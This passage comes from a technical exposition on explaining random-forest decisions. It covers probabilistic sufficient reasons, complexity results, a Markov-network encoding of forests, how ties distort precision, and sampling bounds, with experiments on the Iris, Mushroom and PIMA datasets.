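Counting over a finite dataset is quick for forests too, since running the forest on 10,000 cases takes little time. But Bassan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a subset-minimal relaxed reason for one decision of a tree ensemble, even when the distribution is a finite dataset. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a relaxed reason within any fixed factor of the smallest size, even if the dataset contains only one case.

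Finding a short reason can be hard even when every omitted feature takes its value from the same single case, although checking a set then requires only one run of the forest. Each feature has two possible values, one from the input and one from the other case, and the forest may give the right class for very few combinations. Finding one of these combinations that uses few values from the input can be as hard as finding an assignment that makes a logical formula true. Bassan, Eliav and Gur found a similar effect in neural networks when a fixed baseline supplies the omitted values.

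Like the hardness results for exact reasons, these concern the worst case, and the forests that people actually train may be much easier.

### Reasons averaged over all inputs

Monotonicity returns if we average the precision over all inputs instead of explaining one decision. These are the global reasons of Bassan and colleagues, which name features without giving them values. Here are the averages for the loan forest beside the precisions for the approved applicant from the start of this section:

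| Features fixed | Precision for the applicant | Average precision over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| a | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| a, b | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| a, b, c | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| a, b, c, d | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To see why the average never falls, group together all inputs that share the same values on the fixed features. If the forest approves a share p of a group, its approved inputs have precision p and its refused inputs have precision 1 − p. The average for the group is therefore

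p² + (1 − p)².

Fixing another feature splits the group into parts, and p is the weighted average of the approval shares in those parts. Because the curve is U-shaped, a split can raise the average precision but can't lower it. For example, a group with p = 1/2 has an average precision of 1/2. If it splits into equal parts with p = 1/4 and p = 3/4, each part has an average precision of 5/8. Precision may still fall for an individual applicant, but the gains for others at least make up for the loss. Bassan and colleagues prove this for any distribution and any number of classes.

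A greedy search can find a subset-minimal global reason. It starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose loss lowers the average least, stopping when any further removal would take the average below δ. Because the average is monotone, if no single feature can be removed, no group of features can be either. On a finite dataset, the search takes polynomial time for any model that can classify a case quickly, including a forest. It also takes polynomial time for a single tree when the features are independent.

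A smallest global reason is harder to find, but a greedy search can approximate it by starting with no features and repeatedly adding the one that raises the average most. When the features are independent, the average is supermodular, so a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the loan forest, adding d to the sets ∅, {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c} raises the average by 1/128, 1/64, 1/32 and 1/16. Because the search looks only one step ahead, it can undervalue features that work well together. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed dataset, the result is within a constant factor of the smallest size. The constant depends partly on how strongly these gains vary.

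Global reasons can need many more features than explanations of individual decisions, so they cannot replace short explanations. In the vote of 25 trees, seven features are enough to explain a "yes" at δ = 0.95, but a global reason at the same threshold needs all 25. Even if 24 features are fixed, they split evenly with probability 0.161 and the last feature then decides the vote, so the average precision is only 1 − 0.161/2 ≈ 0.919. An explanation for one "yes" input can use seven features that are all "yes", whereas a global reason must use the same features for every input, and any seven features are usually a mix of "yes" and "no".

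There can also be many global reasons. In this vote, all sets of the same size have the same average precision. If a set needs 13 features to reach the threshold, there are 5,200,300 subset-minimal global reasons. At δ = 1 there is only one, which contains every feature.

### An efficient method for linear models

Koriche and colleagues regard a result about linear models as the main positive result so far for individual decisions. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved it for models that add up the weights of the features with value 1 and compare the total with a threshold. Computing a reason's precision exactly is #P-hard even for these models, but searching for a short reason is easy when all inputs are equally likely, because each feature pushes the decision in one direction regardless of the others.

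They score each feature by the size of its weight, with a positive sign if the feature's value in the input supports the decision and a negative sign if it works against it. In their example, a model has the weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 5. The input (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) has a total of 6, so the model outputs 1. The scores of the five features are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Fixing features from the highest score down raises the precision from 1/4 to 1/2, then to 7/8, and then to 1. A bad choice can lower the precision, as when fixing the second feature after the first reduces it from 1/2 to 3/8.

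For every k, the k features with the highest scores are the best set of that size, so the only open question is how many to take. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a threshold δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Rank the features by score.
3. Use binary search to find the smallest k for which the top k features reach δ*, and estimate each precision by sampling.

An estimation error can change the search's result only if the true precision is very close to the threshold, and a randomly chosen threshold is unlikely to be that close. With probability at least 1 − γ, the search returns a smallest reason for δ*. Its running time is polynomial, growing roughly in proportion to d/(ε²γ²), but Subercaseaux and colleagues already consider it slow for 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01.

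The shift in the threshold can greatly affect length. Subercaseaux and colleagues constructed linear models in which raising δ by a small fixed amount multiplies the size of the smallest reason by nearly √d. A user who cares most about length can aim slightly below δ. The resulting reason is at most as long as the smallest one for δ, and its precision falls short of δ by at most ε.

For linear models with independent features, every locally minimal reason is also subset-minimal. Suppose a locally minimal reason contained a smaller δ-sufficient one, and consider a feature that only the larger reason contains. If the feature works against the decision, we could remove it from the larger reason without lowering the precision, which contradicts local minimality. If it supports the decision, we can add it to the smaller reason without lowering the precision. Adding such features one at a time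 eventually gives a δ-sufficient reason with just one feature fewer than the larger reason, which again contradicts local minimality. This argument fails in the example with ten values because a match on one feature helps only if the other feature also matches.

A forest with two classes is a linear model if each tree tests a single yes/no feature, as in the vote of 25 trees. The ranking works for such a forest. Trees that test several features usually create interactions, so a feature no longer has a fixed score. The ranking can also fail if some features are "yes" more often than others, because fixing a heavily weighted feature gains little if it would nearly always have the right value anyway.

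### Counting exceptions under a size limit

Bounia and Koriche (2023), in *Approximating probabilistic explanations via supermodular minimization*, work with individual decisions and limit the number of features instead of setting a threshold. They want the set with the smallest error, which is one minus the precision. For yes/no features, Bounia and Koriche write the error of a set S as

error(S) = μ(S) / 2^(d − |S|),

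where μ(S) is the number of completions that receive a different class.

The title of their paper seems to conflict with the proof by Bassan and colleagues that precision for a single input is not supermodular. In the loan forest, precision is neither supermodular nor submodular. Submodularity is the opposite property, in which a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller set it contains. For the approved applicant, adding d raises the precision by 1/16 when nothing is fixed and by 1/8 when a is fixed, so precision is not submodular. Adding "not b" lowers it by 1/16 when nothing is fixed and by 1/8 when a is fixed, so precision is not supermodular either.

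Unlike the precision, the count μ never gets worse when another feature is fixed. Fixing a feature can only eliminate exceptions, and adding it to a set of features eliminates at most as many as adding it to one of its subsets, because some are already gone. This makes μ supermodular. In the first table of this section, the number of refused completions goes 9, 1, 1, 1, 0, and the precision falls only because the denominator halves at each step. Among sets of exactly k features, the denominator is the same, so the set with the fewest exceptions also has the highest precision. Both results are therefore correct, since one concerns the count and the other the ratio. If shorter sets are allowed too, one can find a good set of each size and compare their precisions.

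At each step, a greedy search can add the feature that leaves the fewest exceptions. The textbook guarantee is that this search eliminates at least 63% of the exceptions that the best set of the same size would eliminate, but this guarantees very little about precision. Suppose an input to the vote of 25 trees receives "yes" although seven of its features are "no". Fixing those seven eliminates 98.5% of the exceptions, mainly because only one input in 128 agrees with them, but the precision is only 0.048. A useful guarantee has to limit the exceptions that remain, which requires further assumptions about how the features interact.

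Greedy methods can still do well in practice. Bassan and colleagues say they are often effective for individual decisions, even though precision lacks the properties that would justify using them. For decision trees, Subercaseaux and colleagues report that Bounia and Koriche's method finds small relaxed reasons much faster than an exact SAT-based search.

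## Encoding a forest as a Markov network

Searching for relaxed reasons requires counting completions for many sets of values. Potyka and colleagues express all these counts as probabilities in a single Markov network, which is a probability distribution written as a product of functions that each involve only some of the variables. They translate the forest into a graph of statements that attack or support each other, then build the network to describe the graph's consistent states. The network matches the forest's votes but leaves out ties, which can inflate a reason's precision. The graph also gives wrong answers for some forests with three or more classes.

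### Cutting features into cells

The encoding first divides each feature into the cells described earlier, which are ranges of values that no tree distinguishes. A numerical feature with k different thresholds has k + 1 cells, and a feature with a fixed list of values has one cell per value. Two inputs that share a cell on every feature follow the same path through every tree, so they get the same output.

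Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, use the same kind of cells. One of their examples is a forest that classifies irises as setosa, versicolor or virginica:

- **Tree 1** starts with sepal length. If it is at most 5.55, the tree votes for versicolor when the sepal width is at most 2.75, and for setosa otherwise. If the sepal length is over 5.55, the tree votes for versicolor when the petal width is at most 1.55, and for virginica otherwise.
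- **Tree 2** votes for setosa if the petal width is at most 0.75. Otherwise it votes for versicolor when the petal length is at most 4.75, and for virginica when it is greater.
- **Tree 3** uses only petal width. It votes for setosa up to 0.75, for versicolor from there up to 1.65, and for virginica above that.

Petal width has three thresholds, which divide it into four cells. The other three features have one threshold and two cells each. Every possible flower therefore falls into one of 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 combinations of cells. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 features with ten cells each would have 10²⁰.

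### The argumentation graph

The if-then rules of different trees can contradict each other. In the loan forest, Tree 1 has the rule "if a, then approve" and Tree 3 has the rule "if a and not d, then refuse". Both apply to an applicant with a steady income and a short credit history. In a summary of their work, Potyka and colleagues give such contradictions as their reason for using argumentation, a field of AI that deals with conflicting statements. Ordinary logic can also handle the conflict if the rules conclude with "Tree 1 votes to approve" instead of "approve". The SAT encodings avoid contradictions this way.

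The graph contains three kinds of statement:

- one for each cell of each feature, such as "the applicant has a guarantor"
- one for each rule of each tree
- one for each class

Statements about different cells of the same feature attack each other, because a value can lie in only one cell. A statement also attacks every rule whose condition it contradicts, so "not a" attacks "if a, then approve". Each rule supports the class it predicts and attacks all other classes.

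Suppose Tree 2 of the loan forest tests b before c, and Tree 3 tests a before d. The three trees then have two, three and three rules. The graph has 18 statements (eight cells, eight rules and two classes), with 28 attacks and eight supports between them.

A labelling marks every statement as accepted, rejected or undecided. It is consistent if it follows these rules:

- It accepts a statement exactly when it rejects all the attackers, or when the accepted supporters outnumber the attackers that it does not reject.
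- It rejects a statement exactly when the accepted attackers outnumber the supporters that it does not reject.

According to *Abstract Argumentation with Markov Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Potyka, 2022), many earlier rules for such graphs favoured either attacks or supports. The rules above treat the two almost equally, which suits a vote.

Potyka and colleagues use only the consistent labellings that leave nothing undecided. They call these "bi-stable", and "two-valued" means the same thing here. A two-valued labelling accepts exactly one cell per feature. If it rejected all of a feature's cells, each cell would have only rejected attackers, so the labelling would have to accept it. If it accepted two, it would have to reject both, because they attack each other.

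The accepted cells determine the rest. In each tree, they contradict every rule except the one that applies to the input. The labelling accepts that rule, and the accepted rules then act as votes. For an applicant with only a steady income and a guarantor, it accepts these three:

- Tree 1: if a, then approve
- Tree 2: if b, then approve
- Tree 3: if a and not d, then refuse

Approval has two accepted supporters and one accepted attacker, so the labelling accepts it. It rejects refusal, which has one supporter and two attackers. The loan forest has 16 two-valued labellings, one for each input.

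### Variables and factors

*Abstract Argumentation with Markov Networks* (Potyka, 2020) had already shown how to turn a graph of attacks into a Markov network. Each statement becomes a variable with three possible values: accepted, rejected or undecided. The loan forest has 18 statements, so this method would give 3¹⁸ joint assignments, or about 387 million.

The forest encoding needs far fewer, because it groups statements that exclude each other into a single variable. Each feature has a variable whose value is a cell, each tree has a variable whose value is one of its rules, and one more variable holds the class. For the loan forest, the number of joint assignments is

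2⁴ × (2 × 3 × 3) × 2 = 576.

Most of these make no sense. For example, some combine an applicant who has no steady income with the rule "if a, then approve". The network rules them out with factors, which are functions that return a non-negative number. In this encoding, every factor returns 0 or 1:

- The factor φᵢ for tree i returns 1 if the tree's variable names the rule that applies to the input, and 0 otherwise.
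- The vote factor φ_vote counts the votes of the chosen rules. It returns 1 if the class variable names a class with more votes than any other class, and 0 otherwise.

For an input x, rules r₁ to r_t from the t trees, and a class y, the factors multiply to give a weight:

w(x, r₁, …, r_t, y) = φ_vote(r₁, …, r_t, y) × φ₁(x, r₁) × … × φ_t(x, r_t).

The weight is 1 if every part of the assignment is right, and 0 if anything is wrong. Here are three of the 576 assignments, all for the applicant with only a steady income and a guarantor. Tree 1 uses "if a, then approve" and Tree 2 uses "if b, then approve" in each of them:

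| Tree 3's rule | Class | Tree factors | Vote factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if a and not d, then refuse | approve | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| if a and not d, then refuse | refuse | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| if a and d, then approve | approve | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

To turn weights into probabilities, we divide by their sum Z, called the normalising constant or partition function:

P(x, r₁, …, r_t, y) = w(x, r₁, …, r_t, y) / Z.

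Each of the 16 inputs has exactly one assignment with weight 1, because its features determine the rules and the rules determine the class. The other 560 assignments have weight 0. So Z = 16, and each valid assignment has probability 1/16.

Let N be the number of weight-1 assignments that contain the values in brackets. The degrees of sufficiency and necessity are then two conditional probabilities:

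P(class y | values v) = N(y, v) / N(v)

P(values v | class y) = N(y, v) / N(y).

For the loan forest, the first formula gives

P(approve | a) = (7/16) / (8/16) = 7/8,

the same precision as before. The second gives P(not a | refuse) = 8/9. Z cancels in both formulas, so we don't need it to find the degree of a reason.

### The cost of each encoding

Building the graph takes at most quadratic time, so doubling the size of the forest can quadruple the work. This is mainly because each cell of a feature attacks all the others. A feature with 100 cells, for example, has 9,900 attacks.

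Building the network's factors takes log-linear time, slightly more than linear, because the thresholds must be sorted. The later summary gives the time as linear. The factors come directly from the trees, so there is no need to build the graph first.

The encoding takes few computing resources only if the vote factor is stored as a short counting procedure, but many general algorithms for Markov networks store factors as tables. The table for the loan forest's vote factor has 36 rows, while a two-class forest of 100 trees with ten leaves each would need a table with 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ rows.

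This makes standard methods for exact calculation hard to use. These methods arrange the variables into overlapping groups and pass results between the groups. They take polynomial time if every group stays below a fixed size, as Potyka explains, but the vote factor puts all the tree variables and the class into one group.

Adding variables for a running count, such as the number of approvals among the first ten trees, could break up this group. This would work well for the earlier vote of 25 trees, where no two trees share a feature. But in real forests, shared features connect the trees and can make the groups large again. No rearrangement is likely to work for every forest, because counting the completions that keep a class is #P-complete.

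### Finding and counting ties

A two-class forest with an odd number of trees cannot tie. With more classes, there is no such simple way to prevent ties.

Potyka and colleagues prove that deciding whether a forest can tie is NP-complete, even when all features are yes/no and no tree has more than four leaves. Their proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses joined by "and" can be true. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", as in "b or c or not d".

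For a formula with m clauses, they build a forest of 2m trees:

1. Each clause gets a tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The tree tests the three conditions in turn and votes 1 as soon as one holds, so four leaves are enough.
2. Another m trees, each consisting of a single leaf, always vote 0.

The forest ties exactly when all m clause trees vote 1, which means the formula is true. Finding a tie is therefore as hard as solving 3SAT. The number of ties equals the number of assignments that make the formula true, so counting ties is #P-complete.

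Z can therefore be hard to compute. If the formula has n variables, this forest has 2ⁿ inputs, and Z is 2ⁿ minus the number of ties. In a two-class forest with an odd number of trees, Z is the number of cell combinations, but N(y, v) can still be hard to compute.

### How ties change a reason's precision

When two classes tie for first place, the vote factor returns 0 for every class. The network then has no valid assignment for that input, so its precision figures exclude ties.

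We can see the effect by removing Tree 3 from the loan forest. Trees 1 and 2 use only a, b and c, so there are eight inputs:

| Inputs | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Output | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, at least one of b and c | approve | approve | approve | 3 |
| a, neither b nor c | approve | refuse | tie | 1 |
| not a, at least one of b and c | refuse | approve | tie | 3 |
| not a, neither b nor c | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1 |

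Four inputs tie, so Z = 4. The forest approves three of the four completions of {a} and ties on the other, so the network gives P(approve | a) = 3/3 = 1. But {a} is not an exact sufficient reason, because the forest does not approve the tied completion.

This contradicts Potyka and colleagues' claim that a set of cells is a sufficient reason in the graph if and only if it is an exact sufficient reason for the forest. They make a similar claim about relaxed reasons when the features have fixed lists of values. With two classes, every exact sufficient reason for the forest is also sufficient in the graph, but the converse can fail when some completions tie.

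One of the paper's own examples has this problem. For its two-tree diagnosis forest, the paper gives "symptom B is present and the patient is at most 35" as a minimal sufficient reason for a positive result. But symptom B alone, like symptom A in the earlier example, leaves only "positive" or a tie. The graph has no two-valued labelling for the ties, so B alone is sufficient in the graph, and the pair is minimal only for the forest.

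If a share t of a reason's completions tie, then

share of all completions that receive the class = (1 − t) × precision in the network.

The error for a particular reason can be large even when few combinations tie overall. If 2% of all combinations tie and a reason covers 4% of them, up to half of that reason's completions could be ties. This does not affect necessity, which is computed only over inputs that receive the class.

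The iris forest shows how much the treatment of ties can matter. Consider flowers with a sepal length of at most 5.55 and a sepal width over 2.75. These two conditions leave eight combinations of petal length and width. The forest returns setosa for two of them, versicolor for two and virginica for one, and the other three are ties with one vote for each class. With all cells equally likely, the precision for setosa depends on what happens to those three:

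| Treatment of the three ties | Precision for setosa |
|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the network does | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Count them as failures | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Give them to the first class in a fixed order, here setosa | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Add up the trees' class probabilities instead of votes | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Izza and colleagues use a fixed order of classes when they encode majority votes. They also describe the rule in the last row, which the software library Scikit-learn uses to combine trees. Each leaf gives a probability for every class, and the forest averages these probabilities across trees. In their version of the iris forest with leaf probabilities, versicolor narrowly wins all three combinations that tie under majority voting.

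So a precision figure should come with the rule for ties, which should be the same rule the decision-making software uses. The simplest way to fix the network is to add "tie" as another value of the class variable. Every cell combination then has exactly one valid assignment, and P(approve | a) in the two-tree loan forest becomes 3/4.

Potyka and colleagues note that their network is almost a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables before it. It falls short only because a tie leaves the class variable with no possible value, so a rule for breaking ties would make it one.

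### Winning without a majority of the votes

The graph has another problem when there are three or more classes. A forest outputs the class with the most votes, as does the vote factor. But in the graph, every vote for another class is an attack, so a class needs more votes than all the other classes combined.

Suppose seven trees split their votes 3, 2 and 2. The forest outputs the class with three votes. In the graph, that class has three accepted supporters and four accepted attackers, so the labelling rejects it, and it rejects the other two classes as well. Other splits go wrong in different ways:

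| Votes | Forest | Graph | Valid assignments in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | first class wins | rejects every class | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | first class wins | leaves the first class undecided | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | tie | rejects every class | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | tie | rejects every class | 0 |

These cases contradict several of the paper's results. Potyka and colleagues state that the graph accepts a class exactly when the forest outputs it, but the 3, 2, 2 split is a counterexample. They also state that an input has a two-valued labelling exactly when its vote is not tied. The 2, 1, 1 split has a winner but no such labelling, and the 2, 2, 1 split is a tie that has one. Their proofs assume that a winning class has more than half the votes.

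The error also affects their formula for counting ties, which subtracts the number of two-valued labellings from the number of inputs, or from the number of cell combinations when features are continuous. The iris forest has 32 combinations and 32 two-valued labellings, so the formula gives zero ties, but there are three.

Reasons taken from the graph can be wrong too. For an input with a 3, 2, 2 split, not even the complete input is a sufficient reason for its own class, because the graph rejects that class. With a 2, 1, 1 split, no two-valued labelling contains the complete input, so the complete input counts as a sufficient reason for every class.

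None of this affects two-class forests, where the class with the most votes is also the one with more than half of them. With any number of classes, a class that the graph accepts is always the forest's output. The network still works with three or more classes because its vote factor compares the classes correctly. Its Z is the number of cell combinations minus the true number of ties, and both query formulas still hold for inputs that do not tie. The error also does not affect the paper's sampling estimates, because the algorithm runs the forest itself.

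### What the network adds

The features determine every other variable in the network, so adding up the weights of all 576 assignments for the loan forest gives the same counts as running the forest on its 16 inputs. The network adds no information to the forest, and building it doesn't make the counting any easier.

The network expresses questions about trees, features and classes in the same form. For example, the tree variables let us ask how often Tree 3 votes against an approval. It votes to refuse in three of the seven approved cases, so the probability is 3/7. We could also get this answer directly from the forest.

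The network also makes it easy to change how much each input counts, although Potyka and colleagues use only uniform cells. If three quarters of applicants have a steady income, we can add a factor that returns 3 for a and 1 for "not a", which raises Z from 16 to 32. The precision of {a} for approval stays at 7/8, because all its completions have the same weight. But the necessity of "not a" for refusal falls from 8/9 to 8/11, because the one refused applicant with a steady income now counts three times.

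Another factor could exclude impossible inputs. It would return 0 for property without a long credit history, the combination ruled out in the earlier example. With this factor added to the original network, Z = 12 and {a} has the same precision as before, 5/6.

Potyka and colleagues hope that researchers can apply existing algorithms for Markov networks and argumentation to forests. Potyka had earlier suggested that network algorithms might be most useful for counting, since SAT solvers and similar tools are hard to outperform at finding individual labellings. The idea is reasonable, but the large vote factor and the shared features are serious obstacles. A general-purpose algorithm would have to exploit some structure in the forest to do better than plain sampling.

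No later work seems to extend the encoding. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (2024) cites it, but more recent methods for explaining forests mostly use logic directly. Takemura and colleagues write the trees as logic programs, and Izza and colleagues use one logical framework for majority votes, weighted votes and boosted trees. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* deals with the same counting problem as the network by translating the forest and its vote into a logical formula, so that a program called a model counter can count the completions that keep the class.

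## Estimating reasons by sampling from the forest

Potyka and colleagues estimate the probabilities in their Markov network by sampling rather than with a general-purpose network algorithm. They draw random inputs, run the forest on each one, and count how often a reason holds. Running the forest once takes little computation even when counting all its inputs takes a lot, so sampling avoids the problem of the large vote factor. But the accuracy of an estimate depends on the number of samples, and about half of the example reasons from their experiments have around 100 samples each.

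### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a forest and a list of queries. Each query asks for one conditional probability, such as the probability of approval given a (for a sufficient reason) or of "not a" given refusal (for a necessary reason). It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw one cell for each feature, with all cells of that feature equally likely.
2. Run the trees and count the votes.
3. If the vote is a tie, add one to the number of ties and start again.
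4. For each query whose condition holds, record a hit if the target also holds, and a miss if it does not.

The estimate for a query is its hits divided by the total of its hits and misses. The sampling also gives the share of draws that did not tie.

The loan forest without Tree 3 can tie, so it shows every step. Suppose the first five draws are these:

| Draw | Output | Approval, given a | "Not a", given refusal |
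|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, not c | approve | hit | not counted |
| not a, b, c | tie | not counted | not counted |
| a, not b, not c | tie | not counted | not counted |
| not a, not b, not c | refuse | not counted | hit |
| a, not b, c | approve | hit | not counted |

The estimates are now 2/2 for the first query, 1/1 for the second, and 3/5 for the share of untied inputs. The true share is 1/2.

Each draw can be used for every query. The time per draw grows linearly with the size of the forest and the number of queries. On the laptop that Potyka and colleagues used, 10,000 draws took about 50 seconds, or about five milliseconds each. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of features. A forest with 100 yes/no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, but estimating the precision of a reason takes no more samples than it would with 20 features.

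### Draws that match the condition

For each query, step 4 uses only the draws that meet the query's condition. This is called rejection sampling, and it works badly when the condition is rare. Suppose a reason consists of two cells, each with probability 1/20. They occur together in one draw out of 400, so only about 25 of 10,000 draws are useful for this query.

The alternative is to fix the two cells and draw only the other features, so that every untied draw counts. Because the features are independent, fixing some does not change the distribution of the others, and both methods estimate the same probability. Potyka and colleagues suggest starting with rejection sampling, which also estimates the share of ties, and then fixing the cells for queries that need more samples.

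After the switch, draws with one pair of cells fixed are of little use for other pairs. The switch also cannot help with necessary reasons, because they are conditioned on a class, which is known only after running the trees. A simple sampler therefore has to draw inputs and keep those that the forest assigns to that class. If the forest assigns 1% of inputs to the class, 10,000 draws give about 100 samples, which can be used for every necessary reason for that class.

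Fixing cells is this easy only because the features are independent. If the inputs have to resemble real applicants, those sampled with a long credit history should also be older on average, so the sampler needs a model of how the features depend on each other.

### How many samples are enough

Two standard inequalities give a sufficient number of samples. In both, ε is the tolerated error and γ is the chance that the estimate's error exceeds ε.

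Hoeffding's inequality limits the absolute error. The estimate is within ε of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − γ, if the number of samples N satisfies

N ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.005, so 738 samples are enough.

Potyka and colleagues use a Chernoff bound instead, which limits the error as a fraction of the true probability p. The estimate is between (1 − ε)p and (1 + ε)p, with probability at least 1 − γ, if

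N ≥ 3 ln(2/γ) / (pε²).

With the same ε and γ, a reason with precision 0.9 needs about 4,919 samples.

The two numbers are not directly comparable, because 5% of 0.9 is 0.045 rather than 0.05. But Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.045 with 911 samples. For the same accuracy, the Chernoff bound requires 6p times as many samples as Hoeffding's inequality, so it is the worse choice whenever p is above 1/6. This includes every reason that could pass a threshold of 0.9.

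The Chernoff bound is better for small probabilities, such as the failure rate of a good reason, but estimating a failure rate of 1% to within a twentieth of its value still takes about 443,000 samples. Sampling can quickly show that a reason holds about 99% of the time, but takes far longer to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 1.1%.

All these numbers are counts of samples that meet the condition. For the pair of cells with probability 1/400, getting 738 such samples by rejection sampling takes about 295,000 draws, or 25 minutes at five milliseconds per draw. With the pair fixed, every draw meets the condition, so getting 738 samples takes about four seconds.

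Both bounds are also cautious, and an exact calculation gives more information for estimates near 1. Suppose a reason succeeds in all 95 samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±0.14, which does not rule out a precision of 0.87. But a reason with that precision would almost never succeed 95 times in a row. The chance of such a run is 5% at a precision of about 0.969, so the samples support a precision of at least about 0.97 with 95% confidence. Samples can show that the reason is exact only if they cover every possible completion.

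### Testing many candidates

The value γ = 0.05 applies to one estimate. Among 10,000 estimates with a 5% chance of a large error each, there could be 500 large errors. To keep the chance of any large error at 5%, we can divide γ by the number of candidates, and the requirement becomes

N ≥ ln(2 × 10,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 2,580.

This holds even if the candidates share the same samples. Testing 10,000 candidates takes only about 3.5 times as many samples per candidate as testing one, because the number of candidates appears inside a logarithm. But if each candidate needs its own samples, the total is 25.8 million, which takes about 36 hours at five milliseconds per sample.

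A search that uses far fewer samples and keeps the best results will report many false reasons. Suppose 10,000 candidates all have a true precision of 0.85, and each gets 100 samples. By chance, about 10% will succeed at least 90 times. A search with a threshold of 0.9 would then report about 1,000 reasons, with an average estimated precision of 0.91, although none of them qualifies. With 738 samples per candidate, the search would report fewer than one false reason on average.

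A remedy that needs fewer samples is to use the first 100 only to screen the candidates, and to test those that pass on new samples. If 1,000 candidates pass, we only need to divide γ by 1,000, and 2,120 new samples for each are enough. The total is about 3.1 million samples instead of 25.8 million. Screening may reject some good reasons by chance, but selection does not inflate the new estimates as long as we discard the old ones.

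### Experiments on three datasets

Potyka and colleagues tried their algorithm on forests trained on three small datasets. Iris contains measurements of three species of iris, Mushroom contains descriptions of edible and poisonous mushrooms, and PIMA contains medical data for predicting diabetes.

The first stage of the search used rejection sampling to test each cell on its own as a sufficient and as a necessary reason for every class. The second stage looked for sufficient reasons made of two cells, by fixing each pair in turn and drawing about 100 samples. The threshold was δ = 0.9 for both kinds of reason, and sufficient reasons also had to pass the 10% test against the base rate.

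| Dataset | Draws in stage 1 | Time | Untied draws | Samples per single-cell reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 10,000 | 50 seconds | 98% | several hundred |
| Mushroom | 10,000 | 52 seconds | 97.5% | usually over 1,000 |
| PIMA | 50,000 | 256 seconds | 98% | 40 to 260 |

The estimates of the untied share are good, with a margin of ±0.014 for 10,000 draws. A later summary by Potyka and colleagues gives the share as "usually around 99%", slightly above all three figures. Mushroom and PIMA have only two classes, so their forests must have had an even number of trees for ties to occur, and adding one tree would have removed every tie.

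Stage 2 produced its first reasons within seconds, but Potyka and colleagues stopped it after a few minutes, before it could test every pair. Judging by the sample counts, the forest for PIMA divides blood glucose into roughly 200 cells and body mass index into nearly 500. These two features alone give about 100,000 pairs of cells, and testing them all with 100 draws each would take around 14 hours.

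The technical report lists 13 hand-picked sufficient reasons. The last column below shows whether the result is good evidence that the true precision is above 0.9. "Yes" means that a reason with a precision of exactly 0.9 would score at least this high less than 5% of the time, which requires at least 96 successes in 100 samples.

| Dataset | Reason | Class | Estimated precision | Samples | Good evidence for 0.9? |
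|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | petal length in one of three neighbouring cells from 5.0 to 5.25 | virginica | 1.0 for each cell | 407, 392, 414 | yes (all three) |
| Iris | sepal length 5.45–5.5, petal length 3.19–4.7 | versicolor | 1.0 | 95 | yes |
| Iris | sepal width up to 2.25, petal length 2.8–3.19 | versicolor | 0.94 | 91 | no |
| Mushroom | foul odour | poisonous | 0.99 | 4,982 | yes |
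| Mushroom | cap not bell-shaped, cap surface not fibrous | poisonous | 0.90 | 98 | no |
| Mushroom | bell-shaped cap, close gills | poisonous | 0.90 | 98 | no |
| PIMA | glucose over 196.5 | positive | 0.95 | 228 | yes |
| PIMA | body mass index 14.94–15.6 | negative | 0.91 | 104 | no |
| PIMA | family-history score 1.180–1.181 | positive | 0.93 | 44 | no |
| PIMA | no pregnancies, glucose 42–47 | negative | 0.96 | 99 | yes |
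| PIMA | no pregnancies, body mass index 26.44–26.5 | negative | 0.92 | 99 | no |

Seven of the 13 reasons pass this test, but it treats each reason as the only candidate, and the search compared many. If we allow for 10,000 candidates, only the three petal-length cells and the foul odour still pass. The others may well be good reasons, but we would need more samples to show it.

Potyka and colleagues advise reading the estimates of 1.0 as "close to 1" instead of exactly 1. They do not give error margins for the other estimates. The family-history score has the weakest support because only 44 of the 50,000 draws fell into its narrow cell, which gives a margin of ±0.20 by Hoeffding's inequality. Collecting 738 samples by rejection would have taken more than an hour, but fixing the cell would have cut this to about four seconds. The technical report suggests using fixed conditions in stage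 1 as an improvement.

Ties may also have inflated some estimates. The sample counts for pairs are all slightly below 100, which suggests that stage 2 made 100 draws for each pair and discarded the ties. If so, nine of the 100 draws for the second versicolor pair were ties, although only 2% of all Iris draws tied. Counting those ties as failures would lower the pair's estimate from 0.94 to about 0.86, below the threshold.

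Many of the reasons are also too narrow to be very useful. A reason that covers only women with no pregnancies and a body mass index between 26.44 and 26.5 applies to very few patients. Joining neighbouring cells would help. For example, the three petal-length cells combine into "petal length over 5.0 and up to 5.25", which is easier to read and draws on 1,213 samples. If all of them were successes, they would support a precision of about 0.998. Potyka and colleagues note that their program also reports many redundant reasons.

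The technical report's two examples of necessary reasons come from Mushroom, where every feature is a yes/no column. The absence of a foul odour is 0.98-necessary for "edible". The other example, that the gills are not buff-coloured, reaches only 0.76, below the 0.9 threshold. Narrow cells are usually too rare to be necessary. For example, each petal-length cell in Iris has a probability of about 1/24, so it could be 0.9-necessary only for a class with a base rate below 5%.

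### Why most random mushrooms are poisonous

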